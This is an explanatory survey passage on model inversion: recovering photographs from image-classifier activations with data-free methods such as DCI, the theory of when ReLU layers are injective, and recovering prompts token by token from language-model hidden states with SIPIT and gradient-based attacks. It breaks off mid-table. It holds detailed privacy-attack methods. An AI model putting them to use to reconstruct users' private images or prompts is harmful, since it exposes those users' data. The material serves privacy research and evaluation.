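# Zero-shot model inversion: recovering a network's inputs from its activations without its training data

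## Recovering an input when only the network is available

A trained neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a set of numbers, called its activations, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. Model inversion is the attempt to recover an input from the activations it produced. In zero-shot (or data-free) inversion, the person attempting this has the trained network, called the target network here, but none of its training data.

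Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021) addressed this form of the problem for large image networks in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*. Their method, divide-and-conquer inversion (DCI), trains a second network to undo the target network one block (a layer or a few consecutive layers) at a time. They treated inversion as a way to study how networks filter information in the first version of the work, from July 2021, and as a privacy test in the version for the 2022 British Machine Vision Conference.

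The privacy test concerns split computing, in which a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. An eavesdropper on the connection or a curious server operator has the activations, though earlier work usually assumed that this setup protects the user because the photograph never leaves the device. The attacker may also have a copy of the on-device layers, since many products use off-the-shelf networks, but is much less likely to have the training data.

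In symbols, let $F$ be the target network up to some chosen depth, a chain of $L$ layers $F = F_L \circ \cdots \circ F_1$, and let $D$ be the data on which its developers trained it. The task is to find a map $G$, the inversion model, such that

$$G(F(x)) \approx x$$

for new inputs $x$, without access to $D$. The sign is "approximately equal" because different inputs can give the same activations; whether activations ever determine the input exactly is a question of its own. $G$ is also a reusable function. Once trained, it should turn any new set of activations into an image in a single pass.

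### From a photograph to activations

A computer stores a colour photograph of a parrot, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. In this example, the target network is RepVGG-A0, one of the networks that Dong and colleagues inverted. This classifier takes a photograph and outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It computes these scores by passing the photograph through 22 convolution blocks and one final layer.

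A convolution slides a small window of weights across the grids. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. One set of weights produces one output grid, or channel, and a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of them. The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the height and the width. In RepVGG-A0, the first convolution turns the parrot photograph into 48 channels of 112 by 112, or 602,112 numbers, four times as many as in the photograph. The second convolution has a stride of 2 and brings the total back down to 150,528. By the 21st block, each channel is only 14 by 14.

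After a convolution usually comes a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number by zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Values of −0.3 and −5 both become 0, and nothing in that one output number distinguishes them afterwards.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel so that its values stay in a steady range. In a finished network it computes

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

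where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the training data. The training procedure gathers $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as running averages and leaves them in the network. Undoing the formula is easy as long as $\gamma$ is not zero, so this step costs the inverter little. The two stored numbers, the batch-normalisation statistics, matter for another reason: they are a summary of the missing photographs, and it travels with the network.

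An image generator works in the opposite direction to a classifier, taking a latent code (a list of random numbers) and outputting a picture. Dong and colleagues also inverted a generator, the 17-layer SNGAN trained on CelebA's celebrity portraits, to recover the latent code behind a given face. They checked the recovered code by feeding it back into the generator and comparing the new face with the given one.

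The lack of training data is much less of a problem when inverting a generator. Its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, so anyone can sample as many as they need and use them to train an inversion model. Photographs can't be sampled from a formula, so inverting an image classifier requires proxy data, which are synthetic inputs that stand in for the unavailable photographs. DCI gets these from DeepInversion, an earlier technique that adjusts images until they fit the classifier's stored batch-normalisation statistics.

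### This parrot, or any parrot

Researchers use "model inversion" for several tasks. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) distinguishes two. In data reconstruction, the attacker has the network's output for an unknown input and tries to recover that input. In training class inference, the attacker has only the name of a class and looks for a representative picture that the classifier scores highly for that class. A crisp picture of a parrot would succeed at class inference, but it would fail as a reconstruction of the photograph above if the bird faced the other way.

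Another task is extracting training examples, where the attacker wants to recover any images from the training set. Dong and colleagues place part of the earlier optimisation literature here, since it reveals arbitrary training samples rather than targeting a particular input. They study data reconstruction instead.

Networks can memorise some of their training examples, so an image recovered from the training set might come largely from the weights rather than the activations. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which developers hold back from training, and by training the inversion model only on synthetic images. Neither the target network nor the inversion model was trained on the test photographs. Unless the training set contained a near-duplicate, the details specific to one photograph must have come from the activations.

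This rules out memorisation of those images, but some of what appears in a recovered image may still come from general knowledge of photographs held in the inversion model's weights, rather than from the activations. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, for example, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) reduced images to greyscale, computed simple hand-designed descriptions of them (such as edge directions), and trained networks to recover the original colour images from these descriptions. The networks often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly, although the descriptions contained no colour. In other cases they left areas grey or produced the wrong colour. The colour came from a prior, an assumption about what inputs look like, which fills in what the activations do not determine. Every practical inversion method has a prior, and the methods differ most in where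 they get it.

### Earlier routes to an inverse

The most direct route trains no second network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the activations match those of the original image $x_0$. Leaving aside a scaling factor, they minimise

$$\frac{\|F(x) - F(x_0)\|^2}{\|F(x_0)\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha + \lambda_V \sum_i \Big( |\Delta_h x_i|^2 + |\Delta_v x_i|^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

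The first term measures the mismatch in activations, and the other two form a hand-designed prior. The middle term, with $\alpha = 6$, penalizes extreme pixel values. The last term, called total variation, penalizes the differences $\Delta_h x_i$ and $\Delta_v x_i$ between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, which favours smooth patches. The constants $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_V$ set the weights of these two terms. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised $\lambda_V$ a hundredfold between the first layers and the last, and chose its value partly by eye.

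When they turned the prior down, the activations matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. Many strange inputs evidently give nearly the same activations as a photograph, so a close match in activations is weak evidence of a close match in pixels. The same limit applies to their error figures, which are rarely above 20 per cent but measure the distance between activations, as a percentage of the average distance between those of different images.

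The method needs the target network's weights to compute the derivatives for gradient descent, and it repeats the whole optimisation for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that this takes about 6 seconds per image on a graphics processor.

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, keep the matching of activations and drop the hand-written penalties. They express the image as the output of a convolutional network, $x = f_\theta(v)$, where $v$ is a fixed block of random noise and the weights $\theta$ start out random. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in place of the pixels:

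$$\min_\theta \; \|F(f_\theta(v)) - F(x_0)\|^2.$$

Although $f_\theta$ is untrained and its two million weights can fit almost any image, including noise, it helps because it fits some images much sooner than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted such a network to a natural photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two quickly and the last two slowly. If the optimisation is stopped in time, the result is the kind of image that the architecture produces easily, which includes natural images.

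Applied to AlexNet, a classifier with five convolution layers and three fully connected ones (in which every output depends on every input number), this method gave much clearer pictures than total variation did, especially from the fully connected layers. The comparison relies on example images and includes no error figures. Each image takes several minutes to compute. The prior is also still broad. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), a survey, groups untrained networks with older techniques that use general properties of images, such as smoothness, rather than the details of any particular collection.

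Dosovitskiy and Brox took the route that DCI later adapted. They trained a decoder, a separate network for each layer of AlexNet, to predict the image from the activations. The training data were ImageNet's own training photographs, and the decoders went through the set between 15 and 60 times. The training minimised the squared difference between the true image and the predicted one, and the ideal solution to that problem is known:

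$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid F(x) = \phi_0\,].$$

The best prediction from activations $\phi_0$ is the average of all natural images that could have produced them, each weighted by its probability. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image. If the activations determine the parrot's outline but not the pattern of its feathers, the average has a sharp outline and blurred feathers. Blur therefore roughly indicates what the activations leave undetermined.

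Training a decoder requires only pairs of images and activations, not derivatives of the target network, and the trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image. The weakness is that the training images must be real. Ulyanov and colleagues also object that a learned prior biases the pictures towards the data it was learned from, and they found that the decoder's output clearly tended towards an average.

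Removing the blur requires inventing detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), added training penalties for unnatural-looking images, which improved the pictures a great deal. They explain that any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies the new penalty. A reconstructed bird may therefore have sharp, plausible feathers that differ from those in the original image.

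A pretrained image generator takes that exchange further. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors* (2019) gives the general recipe: take a generator $g$ that someone has already trained on a large collection, freeze its weights, and search only for the latent code. For activations, this amounts to

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \|F(g(z)) - F(x_0)\|^2, \qquad \hat x = g(\hat z).$$

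Results tend to look like photographs because the generator outputs little else, which also makes them hard to trust. Dong and colleagues give the example of a husky picture whose activations lead to a picture of a different breed, because the generator adds details that suit dogs in general but are unrelated to the dog in the input. They expect the problem to grow when the generator's training pictures differ from the target network's.

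DCI combines parts of these methods. It keeps the fast, single-pass decoder but replaces the real photographs with synthetic ones, generated by an optimisation similar to Mahendran and Vedaldi's.

### What "without training data" can mean

Having only the network available can mean several things, and a result in one setting is little evidence about the others. In the strictest setting, the inverter has only the weights. The untrained network of Ulyanov and colleagues comes close, since its prior isn't learned from photographs. DCI also fits when the target network is a generator, because the inputs are random draws. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method falls just outside because it uses two averages computed from data. It scales images by the average magnitude of natural images in a training set and adds ImageNet's mean image back before displaying a result. These averages reveal almost nothing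 about any single photograph.

A second grade allows the use of the statistics that batch normalisation stores, and DCI belongs to this grade when it inverts a classifier. Dong and colleagues call the method data-free. It uses no photographs, but the mean and variance of every channel in every normalised layer together give a detailed summary of the training set. This hardly weakens the result as a privacy concern, because an attacker who copies an ordinary network file gets the statistics with it. However, batch normalisation in a finished network is only a multiplication and an addition per channel, so an engineer can merge it into the neighbouring convolution before release. The separate means and variances then disappear from the file, and an attacker would have to find another way to make proxy data.

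An inversion model can also be trained on unrelated public images, but its reconstructions depend on how closely those images resemble the original data. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 530 people from the FaceScrub collection, then trained inversion models for it on three kinds of auxiliary images. The first was more FaceScrub photographs. The second was CelebA, with the 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub removed, leaving 9,881 other people. The third was CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of subjects such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. The inversion models received only the classifier's output scores, not its weights. In the examples Yang and colleagues show, training on other people's faces still gave accurate reconstructions, while training on CIFAR-10 did not. They got a similar result with handwritten digits, where a model trained on five of the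 ten digits reconstructed the other five fairly well. An attacker who knows only that a network handles faces can therefore choose useful auxiliary images.

The most generous setting gives the inverter a pretrained generator. The inverter still has no photographs, but the generator has learned from a large collection of them, and it helps more if that collection resembles the target network's training data. Dong and colleagues doubt that an attacker could find a suitable generator without knowing what the real data looked like.

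### Measuring how close a recovered image is

The simplest measure compares the images pixel by pixel. For an original $x$ and a recovered image $x'$ with $N$ numbers each (150,528 for the parrot), the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \, \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

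where $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in ordinary 8-bit images or 1 after rescaling. Higher is closer, and every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. A typical error of a tenth of the full range gives 20 dB, and an error of a hundredth gives 40 dB.

Good lossy compression of 8-bit images usually scores between about 30 and 50 dB, a range in which most people notice little damage. Ulyanov and colleagues reached between 29 and 31 dB when they removed noise from nine standard colour images. The noise had a standard deviation of 25 on the 255-point scale, so by the formula the noisy images were near 20 dB. An image at 20 dB is visibly poor, though its subject may still be recognisable.

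PSNR is known to penalize small shifts heavily and blur lightly. If the recovered parrot sits two pixels too far to the left, every edge counts as an error, though a viewer might not notice the shift. Blurry predictions score well because the expected pre-image, an average of the possible inputs, is by definition the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this bias when they compared their decoder with the method of Mahendran and Vedaldi. The older method's images looked somewhat sharper but had much larger pixel errors, because colours and small details did not line up with the original.

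LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to measure how similar two images look to a person. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They collected a large set of human judgements about which images look alike and found that distances between the activations of trained networks agreed with these judgements far better than PSNR and other classic measures did.

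To compute it, one passes both images through a fixed network and collects the activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a work on detecting generated images, uses five layers of a classifier named VGG16. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes the distance as

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} w_{ij} \, \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j, \tilde{x}'^{(i)}_j\big),$$

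where $\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j$ is channel $j$ at layer $i$ after normalisation, and the weights $w_{ij} \geq 0$ come from fitting the distance to human judgements. Identical images score 0, and lower is closer. The numbers depend on the fixed network, so an LPIPS value from VGG16 and one from AlexNet are not comparable.

LPIPS scores for DCI need careful interpretation. DCI's training includes a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the target network's activations for the original input and for the recovered one. Dong and colleagues say that perceptual metrics like LPIPS partly inspired this loss. The target network and the LPIPS network are both typically ImageNet classifiers, so training that brings the two images' activations closer in one will probably do the same in the other. Some of the resulting drop in LPIPS may therefore not reflect any visible improvement.

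## When activations determine the input exactly

Activations determine an input exactly if no other input produces the same activations. If this holds for every input, the map from inputs to activations is injective. A single ReLU layer can fail to be injective. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and the identity matrix as its weights, so that its only effect is to replace negative numbers with zero. The inputs (3, −1), (3, −5) and (3, −0.2) all become (3, 0). From that output, we can tell that the first number was 3, but only that the second was zero or less. How much information is lost depends on the input, since (3, 1) is unchanged while every pair of negative numbers becomes (0, 0).

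Two more outputs repair this. If the layer computes the two numbers and also their negatives, it has (3, −1, −3, 1) before ReLU and (3, 0, 0, 1) after it. Subtracting the third output from the first gives 3, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives −1. The same subtraction works for every input, because

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t).$$

In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) prove the general case. Their layer has one filter for each number in the input. These filters have unit length and are at right angles to one another, and the layer also includes a negative copy of each.

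Some networks avoid the problem with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, typically 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. The −1 then becomes −0.1, and dividing by 0.1 recovers the −1.

### Counting equations

Weights can lose information before ReLU does anything. A layer that outputs only the sum of its two inputs turns both (3, −1) and (2, 0) into 2. In general, a linear layer multiplies $n$ inputs by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, one for each output. If some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

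$$W(x + v) = Wx,$$

and nobody can tell $x$ from $x + v$ by looking at the output. No such $v$ exists when the $n$ columns of $W$ are linearly independent, a condition known as full column rank. The input then follows from the outputs $z = Wx$:

$$x = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top z.$$

The $n$ columns have $m$ entries each, so they can be linearly independent only if $m \geq n$. A linear layer therefore needs at least as many outputs as inputs for its outputs to determine the input exactly.

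With a ReLU, a layer needs at least $2n$ outputs to determine every input of $n$ numbers, twice as many as without it. Suppose none of the sums $w_i \cdot x$ is exactly zero at an input $x$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. Each positive output gives an equation, $w_i \cdot x = y_i$, but each zero output gives only an inequality, $w_i \cdot x \leq 0$. If there are fewer than $n$ equations, $x$ can move along some direction $v$ without changing the positive outputs, and a small enough step also keeps the negative sums negative, so two different inputs give the same output. At least $n$ sums must therefore be positive at $x$. The same is true at $-x$, where every sign flips, so at least $n$ sums must be negative at $x$. The number of outputs $m$ must then be at least $2n$, so recovering two numbers requires at least four outputs.

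Having $2n$ outputs does not guarantee injectivity. A ReLU layer that computes $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ has full column rank, yet it sends both (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) to four zeros. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives the exact condition: for every $x$, the rows with $w_i \cdot x \geq 0$ must span the input space. The paper calls such a set of rows a directed spanning set.

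The doubling argument also assumes that inputs can have any sign. Layers after the first usually receive the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, and even the identity layer loses no information on such inputs. A layer inside a real network may therefore need fewer than $2n$ outputs.

### Theorems for random weights

An $m \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries has full column rank with probability 1 whenever $m \geq n$, so the input can be recovered if at least $n$ outputs are positive. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) use this to recover the latent code behind a generator's output. They assume that the weights are independent Gaussians and that each layer has at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. Each output is positive with probability one half, so a layer with $k$ inputs has at least 1.05$k$ positive outputs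 on average, slightly more than the $k$ it needs. They solve the resulting linear equations for the last layer to get the output of the layer before, and repeat this for each earlier layer until they reach the code.

The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, but it remains substantial for short codes. By the binomial formula, 42 outputs include fewer than 20 positive ones about a third of the time, while 2,100 outputs include fewer than 1,000 positive ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

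This guarantee applies to a single code fixed before the weights are drawn. Lei and colleagues state their lemma more strongly, claiming that the layer is injective on all inputs, which is false at this size. For any $k$ rows, some input makes all $k$ sums negative. The other 1.1$k$ rows are independent of that choice, so only about 0.55$k$ of them give positive outputs, too few to determine the input. Such a layer therefore loses information about some inputs, though rarely about one chosen independently of the weights.

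Their tests fit the fixed-input version. On random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, the layer-by-layer method recovered every code of up to 109 numbers, at which point the hidden layer was about 2.3 times the size of the code. Gradient descent on the whole network failed completely for codes of 60 or more numbers. They also inverted a small trained generator of handwritten digits, with a code of 20 numbers and 60 hidden units. The layer-by-layer method recovered most codes accurately, even from noisy images, while gradient descent usually got stuck.

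For arbitrary weights, finding an input can be intractable. With a single layer, the equations and inequalities form a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In the identity example, the program is $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 \leq 0$. With two layers, a point between two solutions may not be a solution. Lei and colleagues give a network that outputs 1 for both (−1, 1) and (1, 3) but 2 for their midpoint, (0, 2).

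They then prove that with four layers it is NP-complete to decide whether any input produces a given output, so no known algorithm can decide this quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. In its simpler two-layer form, every input is either 1 or −1, each hidden unit outputs 1 if a particular clause of the puzzle fails and 0 if it holds, and the final unit adds up the failures, so an input with output zero solves the puzzle. These networks are worst cases built by hand for the proof.

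Noise brings a further difficulty. For random layers that expand at least fivefold, and for small enough noise, Lei and colleagues bound the error in each number of the recovered code by

$$\left(\frac{2}{c}\right)^d \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any observed number, $d$ is the number of layers and $c$ is a constant no larger than 2. Unless $c$ equals 2, the bound grows exponentially with depth. An upper bound does not prove that errors really grow this fast, but it gives a reason to expect trouble when a method inverts many layers one after another, as DCI does.

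### Running the weights backwards

Other results replace the linear equations with a single multiplication by the transposed weights, $W^\top$. Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, consider a layer $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ with Gaussian weights. They construct a synthetic input $\tilde{x}$ by multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$, applying ReLU and setting a random share of the entries to zero. They prove that, with a suitable bias $b$, passing $\tilde{x}$ through the layer approximately reproduces $h$.

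To see why, leave out ReLU and the random zeros. Going backwards and then forwards multiplies $h$ by $WW^\top$, and entry $i$ of the result is

$$(WW^\top h)_i = \|w_i\|^2 h_i + \sum_{l \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_l)\, h_l.$$

The squared length of a random row with $n$ entries is about $n$, so the first term is about $n h_i$. The products in the second term have mixed signs and largely cancel, so that term is of order $\sqrt{nm}$ if the $m$ entries of $h$ are zeros and ones. The first term therefore dominates when $n$ is much larger than $m$. ReLU and a negative bias relax this requirement because they remove the small noise wherever $h$ is zero. It is then enough for $h$ to have far fewer nonzero entries than $\tilde{x}$.

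The proof covers up to three layers, and experiments supported the result for up to six. Computing $\tilde{x}$ from $h$ does not recover the original photograph, because many other inputs would also map back to $h$. Arora and colleagues write that they "abandon the idea of reconstruction". Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments also showed that matching the activations does not guarantee matching the image.

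Gilbert and colleagues go the other way, from $x$ to the activations and back to $x$, and pay for it with an assumption about $x$. They suppose that the input is a combination of a few filters, $x = W^\top z$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and has at most one nonzero entry per channel. They also need $W^\top$ to preserve the squared length of such sparse codes to within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$. The relative error of the recovered input $\hat{x}$ is then at most

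$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} \leq \frac{5\delta}{1 - \delta} \sqrt{\frac{1 + \delta}{1 - \delta}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is 28 per cent. When $\delta$ is above roughly 0.15, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, which is the error of a blank image, so it is uninformative. Random Gaussian filters meet the condition with high probability if they are large enough for the number of nonzero entries in $z$. The theorem covers one layer and assumes that the layer keeps both negative and positive values, as in the four-output example.

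### Why trained image classifiers break the conditions

*Deep Neural Networks are Surprisingly Reversible* (Dong, Yin and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the DCI work, argues that ordinary classifiers rarely meet the conditions of these theorems. Their layers seldom expand the data enough, and those with a stride of 2 often shrink it. Training also makes the weights less like random numbers and favors features that separate the classes over other details.

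Gilbert and colleagues measured the share of nonzero outputs in VGG16, which has 13 convolution layers, on ImageNet photographs. It was 49 per cent in the first convolution layer, about what random weights would give, and 7 per cent in the last. The last layer has as many outputs as inputs, and each nonzero output gives one equation, so there are about 7 equations for every 100 unknowns. About 21 per cent of the layer's inputs are nonzero, so even someone who knew which ones would have roughly three unknowns per equation. The zero outputs add inequalities, but these usually narrow the range of possible inputs without determining a single one.

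The filters in that last layer also overlap far more than random ones. After scaling each filter to unit length, Gilbert and colleagues found that the largest inner product between any two was 0.41, against 0.07 for random filters of the same size. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that the weights in a fully connected layer of AlexNet closely fitted a Gaussian distribution. Despite the overlap, the length condition behind the error bound held to within about 5 per cent in VGG16 for activations from real photographs.

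Meeting that condition did not make recovery accurate. When Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed VGG16's activations after each of its first four pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small window), the relative errors were between 0.90 and 1.05. Setting every activation to zero would give an error of 1. The reconstructions contained some information, since random activations of the same overall size gave an error of 1.41.

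The resulting pictures looked much better than expected from these numbers because a separate decoder, trained on large amounts of real data, turned the activations into images. At the fourth pooling layer, the decoder's images had a relative error of 0.38 when it was given the reconstructed activations and 0.44 when it was given random ones. Most of the visible content of those images must come from the decoder and its record of which position held the largest value in each pooling window. Dong and colleagues write that transposed-weight methods scale only to small images like CIFAR-10's. These tests did use ImageNet, but they hardly count as inverting a deep classifier.

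### Recovering natural images

Someone who inverts photographs does not need to recover every possible input. Suppose that every input to the identity layer satisfies $x_2 = -x_1/3$. Then the output (3, 0) can only have come from the input (3, −1), and (0, 1) can only have come from (−3, 1). The layer is injective on this line but not on the whole plane.

Natural images fill a similarly small part of their space. A grid of 150,528 random numbers looks like static, while most pixels in a photograph of a parrot resemble their neighbours. Gilbert and colleagues cite a long line of research that describes natural images as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. An inverter that uses these regularities needs roughly as many equations as there are ways for photographs to differ, far fewer than the number of pixels.

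Recovery is still approximate because photographs lie only near such a set. A classifier may also discard details that distinguish two real photographs but don't help identify the object, and the inverter must then fill in those details from its prior.

Even if a network were injective, small errors in its activations could cause large errors in the recovered input. For example, if a layer multiplies its second input by 0.001, no information is lost in exact arithmetic, but an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 10 in the recovered number. Such a problem is called ill-conditioned. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) encountered it in *i-RevNet* when they built an ImageNet classifier that can be inverted up to its final projection onto the classes. They avoided it by designing layers with an explicit inverse. Their network shows that good classification does not require discarding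 information, but the target networks that DCI inverts lack such layers.

### Language models and discrete inputs

A language model's inputs are discrete. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt maps to a point in a continuous space of activations, and injectivity only requires that no two prompts map to the same point.

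Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that activations almost always determine the input exactly in decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots. In these networks, the vector of activations at each position, called a hidden state, depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 any two different prompts have different hidden states at their last position. This remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

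Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta$ times its input, and that the prompts *a* and *b* correspond to the inputs 1 and 2. The two outputs are equal only if $\theta = 2\theta$, which means $\theta = 0, and a randomly drawn weight is exactly zero with probability zero. With a ReLU at the end, the outputs would be equal for every $\theta \leq 0$, which may be half of all draws. The proof therefore requires smoother activation functions, such as GELU, which make the hidden state a real-analytic function of the weights (near every point, it equals a power series).

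For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ with last hidden states $r(s;\theta)$ and $r(s';\theta)$, the squared distance

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

is then real-analytic too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. To exclude the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need just one choice of weights that separates the prompts. They can always find one, for example by setting an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the bad weights for all pairs together still have volume zero.

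Training almost surely does not move the weights onto a collision. A step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic map, from old weights to new ones, and it is locally invertible outside a set of volume zero. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't flatten the region into a set of volume zero. Someone who sets weights by hand can still force a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input.

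The individual layers are still not injective on all vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that transformers are not strictly invertible, because their linear, normalisation and attention steps are not, but that they are invertible on the restricted set of inputs they actually receive.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also turn the theorem into a recovery method, SIPIT. It requires a copy of the model and the hidden states of some layer at every position of the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, the secret prompt is *a b*, and each hidden state is a single number, with 0.2 at the first position and 0.7 at the second. The attacker runs each token through the model separately and gets 0.2 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.9 for *c*, so the first token must be *a*. The attacker then appends each token to *a* and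 gets 0.4 for *a a*, 0.7 for *a b* and 0.1 for *a c*, so the second token must be *b*.

This takes at most six trials. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, it takes at most a million trials, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients to try promising tokens first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method did not depend on the text making sense. SIPIT took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

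Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions directly by comparing the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models, and found none. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. These searches cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

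The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position because it checks each token against the state at that token's position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-2, notes that injectivity means there is one correct answer, and that the difficulty is in computing it.

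### Rounding and noise

The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, but the same caveat applies.

The theorem can't hold literally on a computer, where a hidden state can take only finitely many values. In Llama-3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about $2^{17}$. Prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible states, and some of them must share a last state. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so this may not affect real text. It also doesn't limit methods that use the states at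 every position, since each further token adds another 65,536 bits.

Tests of coarser rounding have given mixed results, depending on what was rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. They write that this more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but their 4-bit figures show it growing by a factor of about 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 for Mistral-7B. SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each of these two models with 4-bit weights. This is weak evidence of resistance to noise if the attacker runs the same rounded model, because the rounding then repeats exactly.

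Rounding the activations is a harsher test because it merges nearby states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations. With 4-bit activations, some prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still succeeds with any kind of noise if the error in each hidden state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The room for error can be small. Among their 100,000 prompts, the closest pair of states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. These distances are between whole prompts rather than candidates for one position, so they are only a rough guide.

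### Prompts from deep layers

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an attacker can recover prompts from different depths of larger models. (This is not the Dong who developed DCI.) The attacker also has the weights and the hidden states at every position, but searches differently. The first method, embedding recovery, starts from blank input embeddings, adjusts them by gradient descent until they produce matching hidden states, and then picks the token closest to each embedding. This search fails in deep layers, where the gradients become enormous. The second method, token basis selection, limits the gradients by writing each embedding as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors and adjusting the coefficients.

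They tried both on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 6% | 88 |
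| 8 | Token basis selection | 48% | 83 |
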